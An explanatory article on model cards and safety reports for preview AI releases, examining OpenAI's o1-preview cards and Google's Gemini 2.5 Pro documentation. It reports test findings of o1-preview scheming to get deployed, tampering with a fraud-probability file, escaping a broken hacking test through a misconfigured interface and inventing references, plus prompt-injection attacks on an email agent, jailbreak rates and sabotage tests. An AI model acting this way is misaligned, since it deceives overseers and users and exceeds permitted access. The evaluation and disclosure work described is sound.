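# Model Cards and Safety Reports for Experimental and Preview Releases of AI Models

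## Model cards, release stages and safety decisions

A model card is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes what the model is for, how it performed in tests, where it fails and what the developer has done to make it safe. Developers publish them for the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These models can now reason through long problems and operate software on a user's behalf, so the cards have come to include tests for serious dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

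Developers often release a model to users before they consider it finished. They label it "experimental", "preview" or "research preview", collect feedback, and later promote it to a full release, replace it or withdraw it. People do real work with the model in the meantime, and a safety document helps them only if it describes the version they are using and is available while they are using it. For everyone else, the document's value depends largely on whether a bad test result could have changed the developer's plans. None of these conditions is certain to hold for a preview, because the developer is still changing the model and may see the safety document as something to publish with the finished version.

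### From model card to safety report

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed the model card format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They had noticed that companies used models in policing, medicine and hiring with no standard account of how well the models worked, and that researchers found the errors only afterwards. In one of their examples, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and then showed with others that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

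Mitchell and colleagues proposed that each released model be accompanied by a model card, a record of one or two pages. The card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people or conditions for which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They wrote two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

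Two model card fields are directly relevant to previews. The developer uses "model version" to state which version the card covers and how it differs from earlier ones, so that users can match known bugs to the right version. The developer uses "out-of-scope uses" to warn against tasks the model is unsuitable for, an idea Mitchell and colleagues took from warning labels on food and toys. They accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in full, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

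A two-page model card is enough for a smile detector, which does one thing, but not for a model that writes software and answers questions about chemistry. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, the original model card guidance predates general-purpose AI, and its template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

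Developers have filled that gap with longer documents under several names. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the "system card", on the argument that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product, so a card about the model alone misses much of it. Meta's 22 system cards explain to general readers how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a long report on a new model's limits, safeguards and safety test results. OpenAI's reports include tests by outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Google mostly kept the name "model card". The name is therefore a poor guide to the contents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues work for the software company Red Hat and have their own format to propose, but they make a fair complaint that the lack of a common structure confuses anyone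 trying to compare products.

A frontier safety report is narrower, and in it the developer compares a model with thresholds it has set in advance for severe risks. Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework, which it first issued in May 2024 and has revised three times, most recently as version 3.1 in April 2026. It publishes full results in safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Anthropic's counterpart to the framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. Several companies have publicly promised to report such results. Because the frameworks change, a reader comparing two reports needs to know which version each is based on.

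### The stages of release

A developer's own employees usually use a new model for coding or research before any customer does. Outsiders generally learn little about this internal deployment unless the developer chooses to tell them.

Under restricted access, only organisations that the developer has selected or vetted can use a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available but offered Claude Mythos 5 only to approved customers in its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a successor, aimed at cybersecurity and the life sciences, that is also open only to vetted organisations. Similarly, an August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved people who defend computer systems.

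The experimental release and the preview come next, and Google distinguishes them in its developer documentation. It releases experimental models to gather feedback and considers them typically unsuitable for production, meaning software that customers depend on. According to the same page, previews "may be used for production". But Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to businesses, intends previews only for test environments unless Google states otherwise. That exception makes the two pages technically consistent, though a programmer who reads only one of them may be misled.

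Other companies define release stages differently. OpenAI's *Service terms* groups alpha, preview, early access and beta offers together as "Beta Services". Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* (2026) describes a research preview as earlier in development than a beta and more likely to change significantly, but this definition applies to product features, not models.

At general availability, the developer offers the model as a finished product. Google Cloud defines a generally available product as one that is open to all customers, ready for production and, where applicable, covered by a service-level agreement (a contractual promise about reliability).

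Not every model goes through these stages in order. According to Anthropic's *Features overview*, a feature can enter at any stage and skip others. A model can also be both restricted and a preview. AWS's documentation page *Claude Mythos 5* labels the restricted model a "Preview" and a "Beta Service". A model may also never move past preview. Gemini 2.0 Pro was released only as an experimental model, according to a footnote in the index on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, and the index has no card for it.

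The commercial terms that distinguish a preview from a finished model are spread across separate pages. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give notice periods. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains what may change while a model's name stays the same, and its *Service Specific Terms* covers the legal position of previews. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* is a typical listing for a finished Google model.

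| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Preview: customers, often after a public announcement; early access by invitation only. General availability: all customers (Google Cloud) | Preview: the service terms do not fix who may use it; Daybreak is for approved defenders. General availability: API customers | Preview features: sometimes a sign-up or waiting list. Restricted models: approved customers. General availability: customers of its own API and of partner clouds |
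| Usage limits | Preview: may have tighter limits on the rate of requests. Experimental: tighter limits (Google) | No separate limit for previews in the service terms | No separate limit for previews in the lifecycle and versioning pages |
| Support terms | Preview: no service-level agreement and no commitment to technical support. General availability: service-level agreement where applicable | Preview: "as-is", with no warranty and no indemnity. General availability: indemnity for some copyright and similar claims over API output | Preview: "as-is", temporary, perhaps unsuitable for production. Generally available features: stable and fully supported |
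| Notice before withdrawal | Preview: at least 2 weeks. General availability: a published retirement date | Preview: much shorter notice, "such as 2 weeks". General availability: at least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | At least 60 days for "publicly released" models; no stated period for restricted ones |
| Whether the model behind a name may change | Stable names usually keep the same model. A "latest" name moves to a new model after 2 weeks' notice. Experimental endpoints may change | Preview and finished models alike have undated names that point to a dated version | The model behind an ID stays fixed. Short names for older models point to the newest dated version |

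In practice, developers often give more notice than the minimum. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI told users of o1-preview that it would remove the model in three months, and it gave users of GPT-4.5-preview the same notice. The written terms still give customers few rights. OpenAI's services agreement lets customers terminate after an update that materially reduces what the service can do, but not if the update affects a beta feature. Google Cloud excludes everything before general availability from its deprecation policy.

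The last row of the table matters most for a model card. If a developer can put a new model behind an old name, the existing card may describe a model that nobody uses any more. The March 2025 version of Google's *Experimental models* warned that Google could replace one experimental model with another without prior notice. Google's "latest" names still move between stable, preview and experimental models, though Google now gives warning by email. Anthropic makes the firmest promise, which is not to update the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) behind an existing ID. But it may change the systems around the model, including the safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A card could therefore describe the right weights but out-of-date safeguards.

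Google's and OpenAI's definitions of a preview turn on stability, support and liability. They do not make the label depend on a safety test or a published card. One can defend thinner documentation for a preview on the ground that the model will soon change and that fewer people rely on it. For ordinary defects, such as a tendency to make arithmetic mistakes, that is reasonable. It is much weaker for severe misuse, where the danger depends on what the model can do and who can reach it. Somebody who wants help with a weapon may need only a few good answers, and a lower request limit will hardly stop him. Vetting of users might, which is why a restricted preview and an open one deserve different treatment even when they carry the same label. (Statutes draw their own line between a preview and a release.)

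### From a test result to a release decision

Frontier safety frameworks use different terms but call for much the same reasoning. It begins with a threat model, a description of how harm could occur. For example, a developer that fears its model could help criminals break into company networks has to say which criminals, what they cannot do today, and which missing step the model would supply. The added danger is small if skilled gangs can already do everything the model offers, but large if the model would let an amateur do a skilled person's job.

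The developer uses the threat model to build tests, such as simulated networks that the AI model must penetrate. It then tries to bring out the most that the model can do, a process called elicitation. A model that has no tools, gets one attempt and tends to refuse dangerous requests may look harmless. The same model may do far better with a terminal, ten attempts, more computing time and training that leaves out the refusals. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence of low ability, though a high score is hard to dismiss even then.

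The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that it set beforehand. Setting it beforehand matters because a company with a launch date has an incentive to play down a bad result. Google DeepMind commits to detecting when a model reaches such a threshold at any point in its lifecycle, preparing plans in advance to reduce the risk, and involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", wording that leaves much of the decision about outside scrutiny to Google.

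If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen requests with classifiers, vet customers or protect the weights from theft. It should then test these safeguards, since a classifier offers little protection if attackers can get past it by rewording their requests. Someone in the company must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because a score isn't enough to decide this, and choose whether to release the model to everyone, only to vetted users, or to nobody yet.

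A model card's publication date does not show whether the tests it reports could have influenced the release decision. A developer may run every test before launch, use the results to make that decision, and publish the card a month later. The tests could then have changed the decision, but early users had no way to know what the company had found. A card can also appear on launch day and report tests that were run too late to affect the decision. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives one "published or updated" date for each card, which alone does not show when the first version appeared.

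An invented example, with invented numbers, shows how a developer can test a model below its safety threshold and then release a later version above it. The developer sets its threshold for cyberattacks at solving 50% of a set of 40 tasks. On 1 March it tests a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in training, which solves 14 tasks, or 35%. Because the set is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 20% to just under 50%. The developer concludes that the model is below the threshold and plans a preview without extra cyber safeguards. During March it trains the model further on programming. The preview opens on 29 March with the new checkpoint, which the developer has not tested on the 40 tasks. It would have solved 22 of them, or 55%.

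The card correctly reports 35%, but the conclusion that the released model is below the threshold is false. That conclusion assumed, without saying so, that the tested checkpoint was at least as capable as the released one. It would have held if the tested checkpoint had been the stronger of the two. The developer could fix the argument by repeating the tests on the final checkpoint, which would take some days, or by requiring the tested score to be below the threshold by a set margin. If similar rounds of training had previously raised scores by up to 20 percentage points, only a tested score below 30% would have reassured the developer much, so 35% would have been too high.

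### Results on reasoning and results on action

Reports on these models contain two broad kinds of results. The first kind, reasoning results, covers how well a model works through a problem before it answers. The most common reasoning result is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. A model's score can vary considerably with how long it may think and how many attempts it gets, so scores are hard to compare unless the report states those conditions. A score can also rise because the questions were in the training data.

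Chain-of-thought monitoring provides a different kind of evidence. A person or a second model reads the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem, for warning signs such as a remark that the easiest way to pass a test is to fake the result. This can expose misconduct that isn't visible in the final answer. But the text may omit some of what led to the answer, and training a model to avoid suspicious remarks may produce one that misbehaves without mentioning it. A chain of thought with no warning signs is therefore only mildly reassuring. Outsiders can conclude even less from it when a developer shows users only a summary.

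Agentic results concern what a model does when it pursues a goal over many steps with a browser, a terminal or other tools. The simplest is the share of tasks completed. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomy, has made a related measure popular, the time horizon. Testers time skilled people on tasks of many lengths, let the model try the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes. In a simplified form the curve is

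p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time that a skilled person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks grow longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. With h at two hours and b at 1, the model has an 80% chance only on tasks of about 30 minutes. A time horizon thus means little without the success rate that goes with it. Nor does it measure how long the model itself works, because t is human time.

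An agent that reads web pages and email is also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger. Testers report the share of attacks that succeed, but a small share can be misleading because attackers can try repeatedly. If one attack in 100 works and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The results also depend on whether the testers used a fixed list of attacks or kept adapting them to the defences, as a real attacker would.

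An agent can act outside its permitted scope even when no one is attacking it. It may delete files it had no instructions to touch, or access a computer system that the rules of its task put out of bounds. Testers count how often this happens, but they can easily miss rare cases. If an agent stays within its limits in all 100 test runs, the true rate of violations could still be as high as about 3 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a preview with a million users would produce a great many incidents.

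An agent's test results depend heavily on the product around the model. An agent that must ask permission before sending an email is safer than one with the same weights that can send it without asking, and developers are likely to adjust such checks as they get feedback on a preview. An agent's model card therefore needs to specify the tools and permissions used in the test as precisely as the checkpoint.

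## OpenAI o1-preview: one card for several versions of a model

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 as an early version of o1, a model that reasons in a chain of thought before it answers. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), dated 12 September, covered o1-preview and o1-mini, a faster model for programming. Although the full o1 was still three months from release, OpenAI wrote that the card's results applied to "the full family of o1 models" and that scores for the model in use might vary slightly. OpenAI released the full o1 with a second card in December, and a dispute began over which version it had tested.

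### What the first card reported

OpenAI sent the models requests for hateful content, criminal advice and similar material, and used a grading program to count the safe responses. On the standard set of requests, o1-preview and the older GPT-4o both scored about 99%. On a harder set, GPT-4o scored 71.3% and o1-preview 93.4%. The new model was also less likely to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

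The results on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, were more mixed. On StrongReject, an academic test that uses the most effective tenth of known jailbreaks for each request, o1-preview scored 0.84, up from 0.22 for GPT-4o. But when outside testers used automated attacks that repeatedly searched for gaps, o1-preview resisted only 44% of the time, and o1-mini 15%. The 44% is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could do. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks that people had written against earlier versions, and o1-preview generally resisted them better. That is a sensible check, but an easier test than new attacks written for o1-preview would be.

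OpenAI monitored o1-preview's chain of thought by prompting GPT-4o to look for deception in the model's reasoning and answers. The monitor flagged 811 of 102,443 responses to synthetic prompts, or 0.79%. In 389 cases, the chain of thought contained evidence that the model "knew" its answer was false. Typically, a user had asked for references, and the model, which could not search the internet, made some up. In one case, it noted in its reasoning that it could not retrieve real links to brownie recipes, then supplied a list of recipes with invented links. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

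The monitor had been 92% accurate on a small set of deceptive and honest examples. That figure doesn't show how many deceptive responses it missed, which readers need to know before trusting a rate below 1%. OpenAI called the monitor rudimentary and said it was an open question whether a chain of thought accurately reflects the model's thinking.

Two outside organisations tested how the models behaved as agents. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI systems, gave o1-preview a goal, strongly urged it to pursue that goal, and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In some runs the model chose the developers' preferred option during testing so that it would be deployed and could pursue its own goal afterwards. In another run it edited a file to raise a transaction's estimated probability of fraud from 86% to 96%, because it needed 95% to flag the transaction. Apollo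 concluded that o1-preview had the basic capabilities for simple scheming of this kind. It believed that the model could not cause a catastrophe that way, but called this a subjective judgement that it could not settle with its tests.

METR had access to o1-preview from 3 September and finished on 9 September, three days before the date on the card. It found that the model did no better on long tasks than the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But METR declined to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because a little work on the agent scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools) had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

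In one of OpenAI's own hacking tests, a version of o1-preview without safety training had to break into a program on another machine, but the program had failed to start because of a bug. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface for the test system, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but wrote that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking", meaning that the model had gathered extra resources to reach its goal.

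### The "medium" rating and the missing laboratory test

Under the Preparedness Framework of the time, OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or below. Its Safety Advisory Group rated o1-preview medium for persuasion and weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. In the persuasion test, human judges compared the model's arguments with replies people had posted on an internet debating forum. An o1-preview argument had about an 82% chance of being judged more persuasive than a human one, compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

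OpenAI based the weapons rating on biology. It mostly tested versions without safety training, so that refusals would not hide the model's capabilities. Biologists with doctorates compared the model's answers with those of human experts and preferred the model's for accuracy 72% of the time. Six biologists who used it for a week all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which met its definition of medium. It ruled out a high rating, reasoning that a novice would also need hands-on laboratory skills, which the model could not replace.

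An October 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence challenged that last step. OpenAI was developing a hands-on laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview before the test was complete, offering three multiple-choice tests instead. The blogger argued that such tests could support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice and the model clearly failed them.

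The model did not clearly fail. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the final o1-preview scored 81%. The benchmark's creators had found that human experts with internet access scored about 79%, a comparison OpenAI left out. On a second test, about practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, o1-preview scored just under 70%, and OpenAI gave no human score. The model fell well short only on the third test, about copying and combining pieces of DNA, where it scored 39% against roughly 60% for experts who had specialised software that the model lacked. The US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models such tools and saw no clear effect on this test. OpenAI used only 33 questions for this test, so the 95% confidence interval around the model's score runs from about 25% to 56%.

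Planned Obsolescence argued only that the evidence was inconclusive, not that o1-preview deserved a high rating, and it credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make the criticism possible. The objection seems right. OpenAI had good evidence that the risk was at least medium and much weaker evidence that it was below high. The release depended on the risk being below high, because a high rating would have obliged OpenAI to hold the model back until safeguards had reduced the risk.

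### A near-final model and a final one

OpenAI disclosed that most of the scores behind these ratings came from a "near-final" model. It wrote that the final model showed "slight further improvements on several evaluations" and gave the new scores for some tests.

| Test | Near-final o1-preview | Final o1-preview | Version without safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 28.4% | 41.4% | 38.4% |
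| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 73.1% | 81% | 74.5% |
| Hacking contests, high-school level | 26.7% | 43.0% | about the same as the final model |
| Hacking contests, professional level | 2.5% | 7.3% | about the same as the final model |

"Slight" understates these changes, and OpenAI itself called the gains "nontrivial" where it reported the individual tests. The final model solved nearly 50% more software tasks than the near-final one. On both SWE-bench Verified and ProtocolQA, it also outscored the version without safety training, which OpenAI had used as its worst case. OpenAI wrote that the SWE-bench result did not change its classification.

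### The December card

The full o1 received the same ratings in December as o1-preview had in September. Yet it scored no better than the preview on many of the published tests, and worse on some, which surprised people who had used both. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his newsletter post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had run at least some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint. He had written a whole draft about the odd results before he learned this.

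Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote on social media that the lower scores on the Preparedness tests came from a checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". He wasn't sure why the company had not communicated this better. Asked why OpenAI did not rerun the tests and revise the card, he answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. He added that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to show off what they could do.

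Mowshowitz replied that this was exactly why OpenAI should test the released model. Publishing scores from a weaker version loses a company only some publicity if it is advertising the model, but makes the model look safer than it is if the scores are meant as evidence of safety. He did not think o1 was likely to deserve a high rating, though he would not have been surprised by a medium in another category. He worried more that the same mistakes could one day lead OpenAI to rate a model medium when its abilities were high. He also complained that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it had tested o1 pro, a companion version. He sent OpenAI his questions and a draft on 11 December and had no substantive reply two days later, so Roon's informal posts are the closest thing to a company position in his account.

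Mowshowitz overstated part of his case by treating nearly every result in the card as uninformative, when Roon had written only that "some" of the benchmarks did not use the released version. He also acknowledged that OpenAI might have repeated the tests privately before release. If it did, the ratings could have been sound despite the flawed published evidence for them. Customers would still have been reading a weaker model's scores under the name of the model they were using.

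Later figures partly support Roon's claim. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that o1 scored 48% on SWE-bench Verified, above the 41.4% it had reported for the final o1-preview. But o1-preview still had the highest overall score on a set of tasks that included setting up servers and creating a Bitcoin wallet.

### When an earlier result carries over

A test on an earlier checkpoint can support the claim that the released model is at least as capable as the score suggests, unless later training removed the ability, which is uncommon over a few weeks of improvement. OpenAI could therefore safely carry over the finding that o1-preview could help biology experts. Ratings of "low" and "not high" depend on the opposite claim, that the released model is no more capable than the score suggests, and that claim needs a separate argument.

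A small change in training can produce a large change in score, so it isn't enough to argue that little changed between the two checkpoints. Suppose a model can repair a program but often returns the repair in the wrong format. A short round of training on following instructions would raise its score sharply without teaching it anything about programming. METR found that few of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limits, which suggests that this was a real possibility. The earlier result would still have set an upper limit if the testers had first overcome the formatting problem in another way, such as with better scaffolding or special training.

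A developer can also rely on the margin between a model's score and the level that would change its risk rating. The near-final o1-preview solved 2.5% of the professional hacking tasks and the final model solved 7.3%. The score nearly tripled, but a model that fails more than 90% of such tasks is still poor at them, so a low rating could still be justified. The eight-point rise on ProtocolQA matters much more because it took the model from below the expert score to slightly above it. OpenAI had not tied its ratings to fixed scores, so outsiders could not calculate how much margin was left.

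Neither argument works well for refusals, jailbreaks or deception. Further training can make a model safer in one respect and less safe in another, so an earlier checkpoint's results don't set an upper or lower limit for the released version. The only reliable approach is to rerun those tests on the version that will be released.

OpenAI was more explicit about checkpoints when it released o3-mini, a faster reasoning model. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), dated 31 January 2025, lists two checkpoints in its section on the scope of testing, a near-final one and the one OpenAI launched. External red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges used the near-final checkpoint, and all other tests used the launched one. OpenAI wrote that the two shared a base model and differed only by "small incremental post training improvements", and that it had determined the results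 from the near-final checkpoint remained valid.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI noted an exception. A non-final checkpoint scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's internal tools, while the launched model scored 39% with a simpler public scaffold. OpenAI cited performance on this benchmark when it rated o3-mini medium for autonomy, a first for its models. Using the earlier checkpoint was defensible there because a high score was a reason for more caution. Carrying over the red teaming was harder to justify, because the card has no side-by-side jailbreak results for the two checkpoints and o1-preview's score on SWE-bench Verified had already risen 13 points between a near-final model and the final one.

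<!-- Note to the editor: the table of tests by checkpoint for the December 2024 o1 card, and OpenAI's reason for carrying results over, are missing. The research tool refused that card as a source and said not to look for it elsewhere, so I did not use S2. What the section tells of the December card comes from Mowshowitz's post (S3). -->

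## Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental: a public release without a model card

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model it called its most intelligent, and let anyone use it for free. It published no model card for the next 22 days. The dispute over this release was about whether a developer may delay a model card by calling the model "experimental", whereas the earlier dispute over o1 was about which version OpenAI had tested.

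### From experiment to finished product

Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Kavukcuoglu (2025), wrote that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days Google opened it to all Gemini app users. 9to5Google reported that Google did this because it wanted more people to have the model as soon as possible. In early April Google added a public preview with higher usage limits, and The Decoder expected this version to perform as well as the experimental model.

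On 2 April a Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Google told TechCrunch that it had not yet published one because it considered the model an "experimental" release (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card at that point either.

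Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. It was about six pages long and contained benchmark scores, a few automated safety results and a list of the kinds of tests Google had run. Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a full technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. On 28 April, Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause AI development. The 28 April version probably also contained the first dangerous-capability results, since Google corrected them in the next version, on 9 May.

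Google also kept changing the model. On 6 May it released an updated preview with stronger programming skills, a couple of weeks ahead of schedule (Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*). A third preview, named 06-05, followed in June, and Google announced that it would end support for the May preview on 19 June, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, a post on the forum LessWrong. 9to5Google reported that Google made the model generally available on 17 June, unchanged from the 06-05 preview.

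Google DeepMind's index dates the finished model's card to 27 June. In the card, Google revised the names of the versions to make them easier to tell apart and referred readers to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), for details. The report contains leaderboard data from 16 June, so anyone who had built on the May preview had at most three days to read it before support for that preview ended.

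If a card is due only when a model stops being experimental, some models will never get one, as happened with Gemini 2.0 Pro. When Google released it in February 2025, it was the best Gemini model at coding and could take in two million tokens (pieces of words) at once. Google tested it for dangerous capabilities and later published some of the results as comparison figures in the documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the technical report, Google referred readers to its blog posts for more on Gemini 2.0 Pro.

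### What Google disclosed, and when

Google ran the benchmarks for its first card through its public API on the version released on 25 March, so the scores applied to the model people were using. This avoided the main fault of OpenAI's card for o1. Three days after releasing the May preview, Google published an updated card with both versions' scores side by side.

| | Google, 16 April: March version | Google, 9 May: May version | Google, technical report: finished version |
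|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA diamond) | 84.0% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified), choosing among several attempts | 63.8% | 63.2% | 67.2% |
| Hard hacking challenges | No result | 4 of 12, the same as the March version | 6 of 12 |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | No result | Average score 0.73, where 1 is a good human solution (March version) | Best runs at 50% to 125% of the best expert solutions |
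| Awareness of its own situation | No result | 2 of 11 challenges (March version) | 2 of 11 challenges (March version) |
| Prompt injection, most successful attack | No result | No result | 63.8% |

The May preview was slightly worse than its predecessor at mathematics and science, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 70.4% to 75.6%. An update to a preview can therefore make the model worse for some users, and in this case they could see the decline in the model card.

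The safety figures in the April card were much harder to use. Google published only the change in the rate of policy violations since an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For text, the rate had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, which could mean a drop from 5% to 1.4% or from 40% to 36.4%. For answers about images, Google reported a fall of 4.2 points in April, but in May it recalculated the figure for the same March model with improved tests and got a fall of only 0.8 points. Readers in April could not tell how much the reported improvement depended on the test. For the finished model, Google reported a rise of 1.8 points. It warned that results from different editions were not comparable, and said that staff who checked the flagged answers found mostly false alarms or minor breaches.

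Only the technical report gave absolute violation rates. When Google used other AI models to attack Gemini automatically, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The April card contained even less about the model's behaviour as an agent. SWE-bench Verified was the only agentic result, and Google did not discuss what might go wrong when the model used tools. People were already building agents with it. On 28 March Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, set the experimental model to play the video game *Pokémon Blue* in public. It finished on 2 May, after 813 hours. The May preview later finished in 406.5 hours. Google presents these runs as evidence of long-term planning, but the halved time doesn't show how much the model itself had improved, because Zhang kept changing the agent's software during the first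 run and used a fixed version for the second. The agent also struggled to read the screen, so Zhang's software had to supply the information as text.

A more serious gap concerned prompt injection. For the technical report, Google tested an agent that could read and send a user's email. An attacker sent the user a message with hidden instructions to forward private information, such as invented passport numbers. Google then measured how often the agent obeyed when the user asked for a summary of the message. It used three automated methods to develop the instructions and tested the best instructions from each on 500 new conversations. They succeeded 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of the time. The two more successful methods let the attacker see how likely the model was to comply and adjust the instructions, so the 30.8% may be closer to what an ordinary criminal could achieve. The rates were 36 to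 57 percentage points lower than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google attributed to new training against such attacks. Still, a programmer who connected the experimental model to an inbox in April would have wanted to know that the attacks often worked.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". One of these, Cyber Uplift Level 1, applies to a model that could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks to a tenth or less. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. The gap between them is wide enough that if a model tests below the alert threshold, no successor should exceed the critical level before the next round of tests.

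Google's alert threshold sets a margin in advance, which gives Google a better argument for applying one version's test results to another than OpenAI's assurance that the differences were small. It also means that Google does not have to test every model before release. In the May card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The argument depends on progress staying within the pace Google assumes, but Google published neither that pace nor the scores it uses as alert thresholds, so outsiders could not check the margin.

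In testing, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below every critical level but crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google concluded that a revision in the next few months might reach that level, and said it would test more often and speed up its protections. This was probably the most important fact for users that the April card left out.

The alert influenced Google's later testing. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the May preview but relied on the March results for the other dangers. The May preview again solved four of the 12 hard challenges, and the finished model solved six. These challenges are set at the level of an experienced security professional. In May, Google wrote that the model struggled with "most" of them, but changed this to "many" in the technical report.

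The increase from four to six may have little to do with the model. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and it allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 30 and 50 attempts per challenge for the technical report, depending on the challenge. It did not state the number of attempts in the May card. A model with a 3% chance on each independent attempt has about a 26% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 50. With only 12 challenges, luck could also explain the difference.

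RE-Bench results varied even more with the method of scoring. In this benchmark an agent works on machine-learning research problems that take a skilled person several hours, such as speeding up a training program without changing its output. Google ran five of the seven problems, leaving out two that needed internet access. It scored each attempt as

(s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀),

where s is the agent's result, s₀ the result of a poor starting solution and s₁ that of a good human one. In the text of the May card, Google wrote that the model achieved roughly 10% to 30% of expert performance on average. In a table in the same card it gave an average of 0.73, which it had recalculated with METR's method. That method credits an agent with the best of many runs within a time budget, here 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Measured this way, the finished model matched or beat the best expert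 solution in two cases. It remained below Google's alert threshold, which the company had deliberately set above human performance because the tasks are short and self-contained. That may be a reasonable choice, but a reader who saw only the phrase "10–30%" would have formed quite a different idea of the model.

Google also tested whether the model could undermine human control. In five challenges, the model had to pursue a hidden aim without arousing suspicion, for example by cheating in a customer service job, and it solved two. In another 11, it had to understand its own situation and change it, and it again solved two. Its best result in the second set was on a task that required editing a configuration file to give itself access to more tools, where it succeeded in a little under half of its attempts. Google concluded that the model was too weak at both kinds of challenge to reach the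 critical level. Google stated in the technical report that it had run these tests on the March version, so its conclusion about the finished model rests on the earlier one.

To assess weapons risks, Google relied mainly on experts' judgement of the model's written answers. The experts found that the model gave accurate and detailed information that might lower some barriers for people with few resources, but that it did not consistently get them past the most difficult stages. Google did no such assessment for chemical weapons. It left chemistry to its external testers and did not include their findings in the May card.

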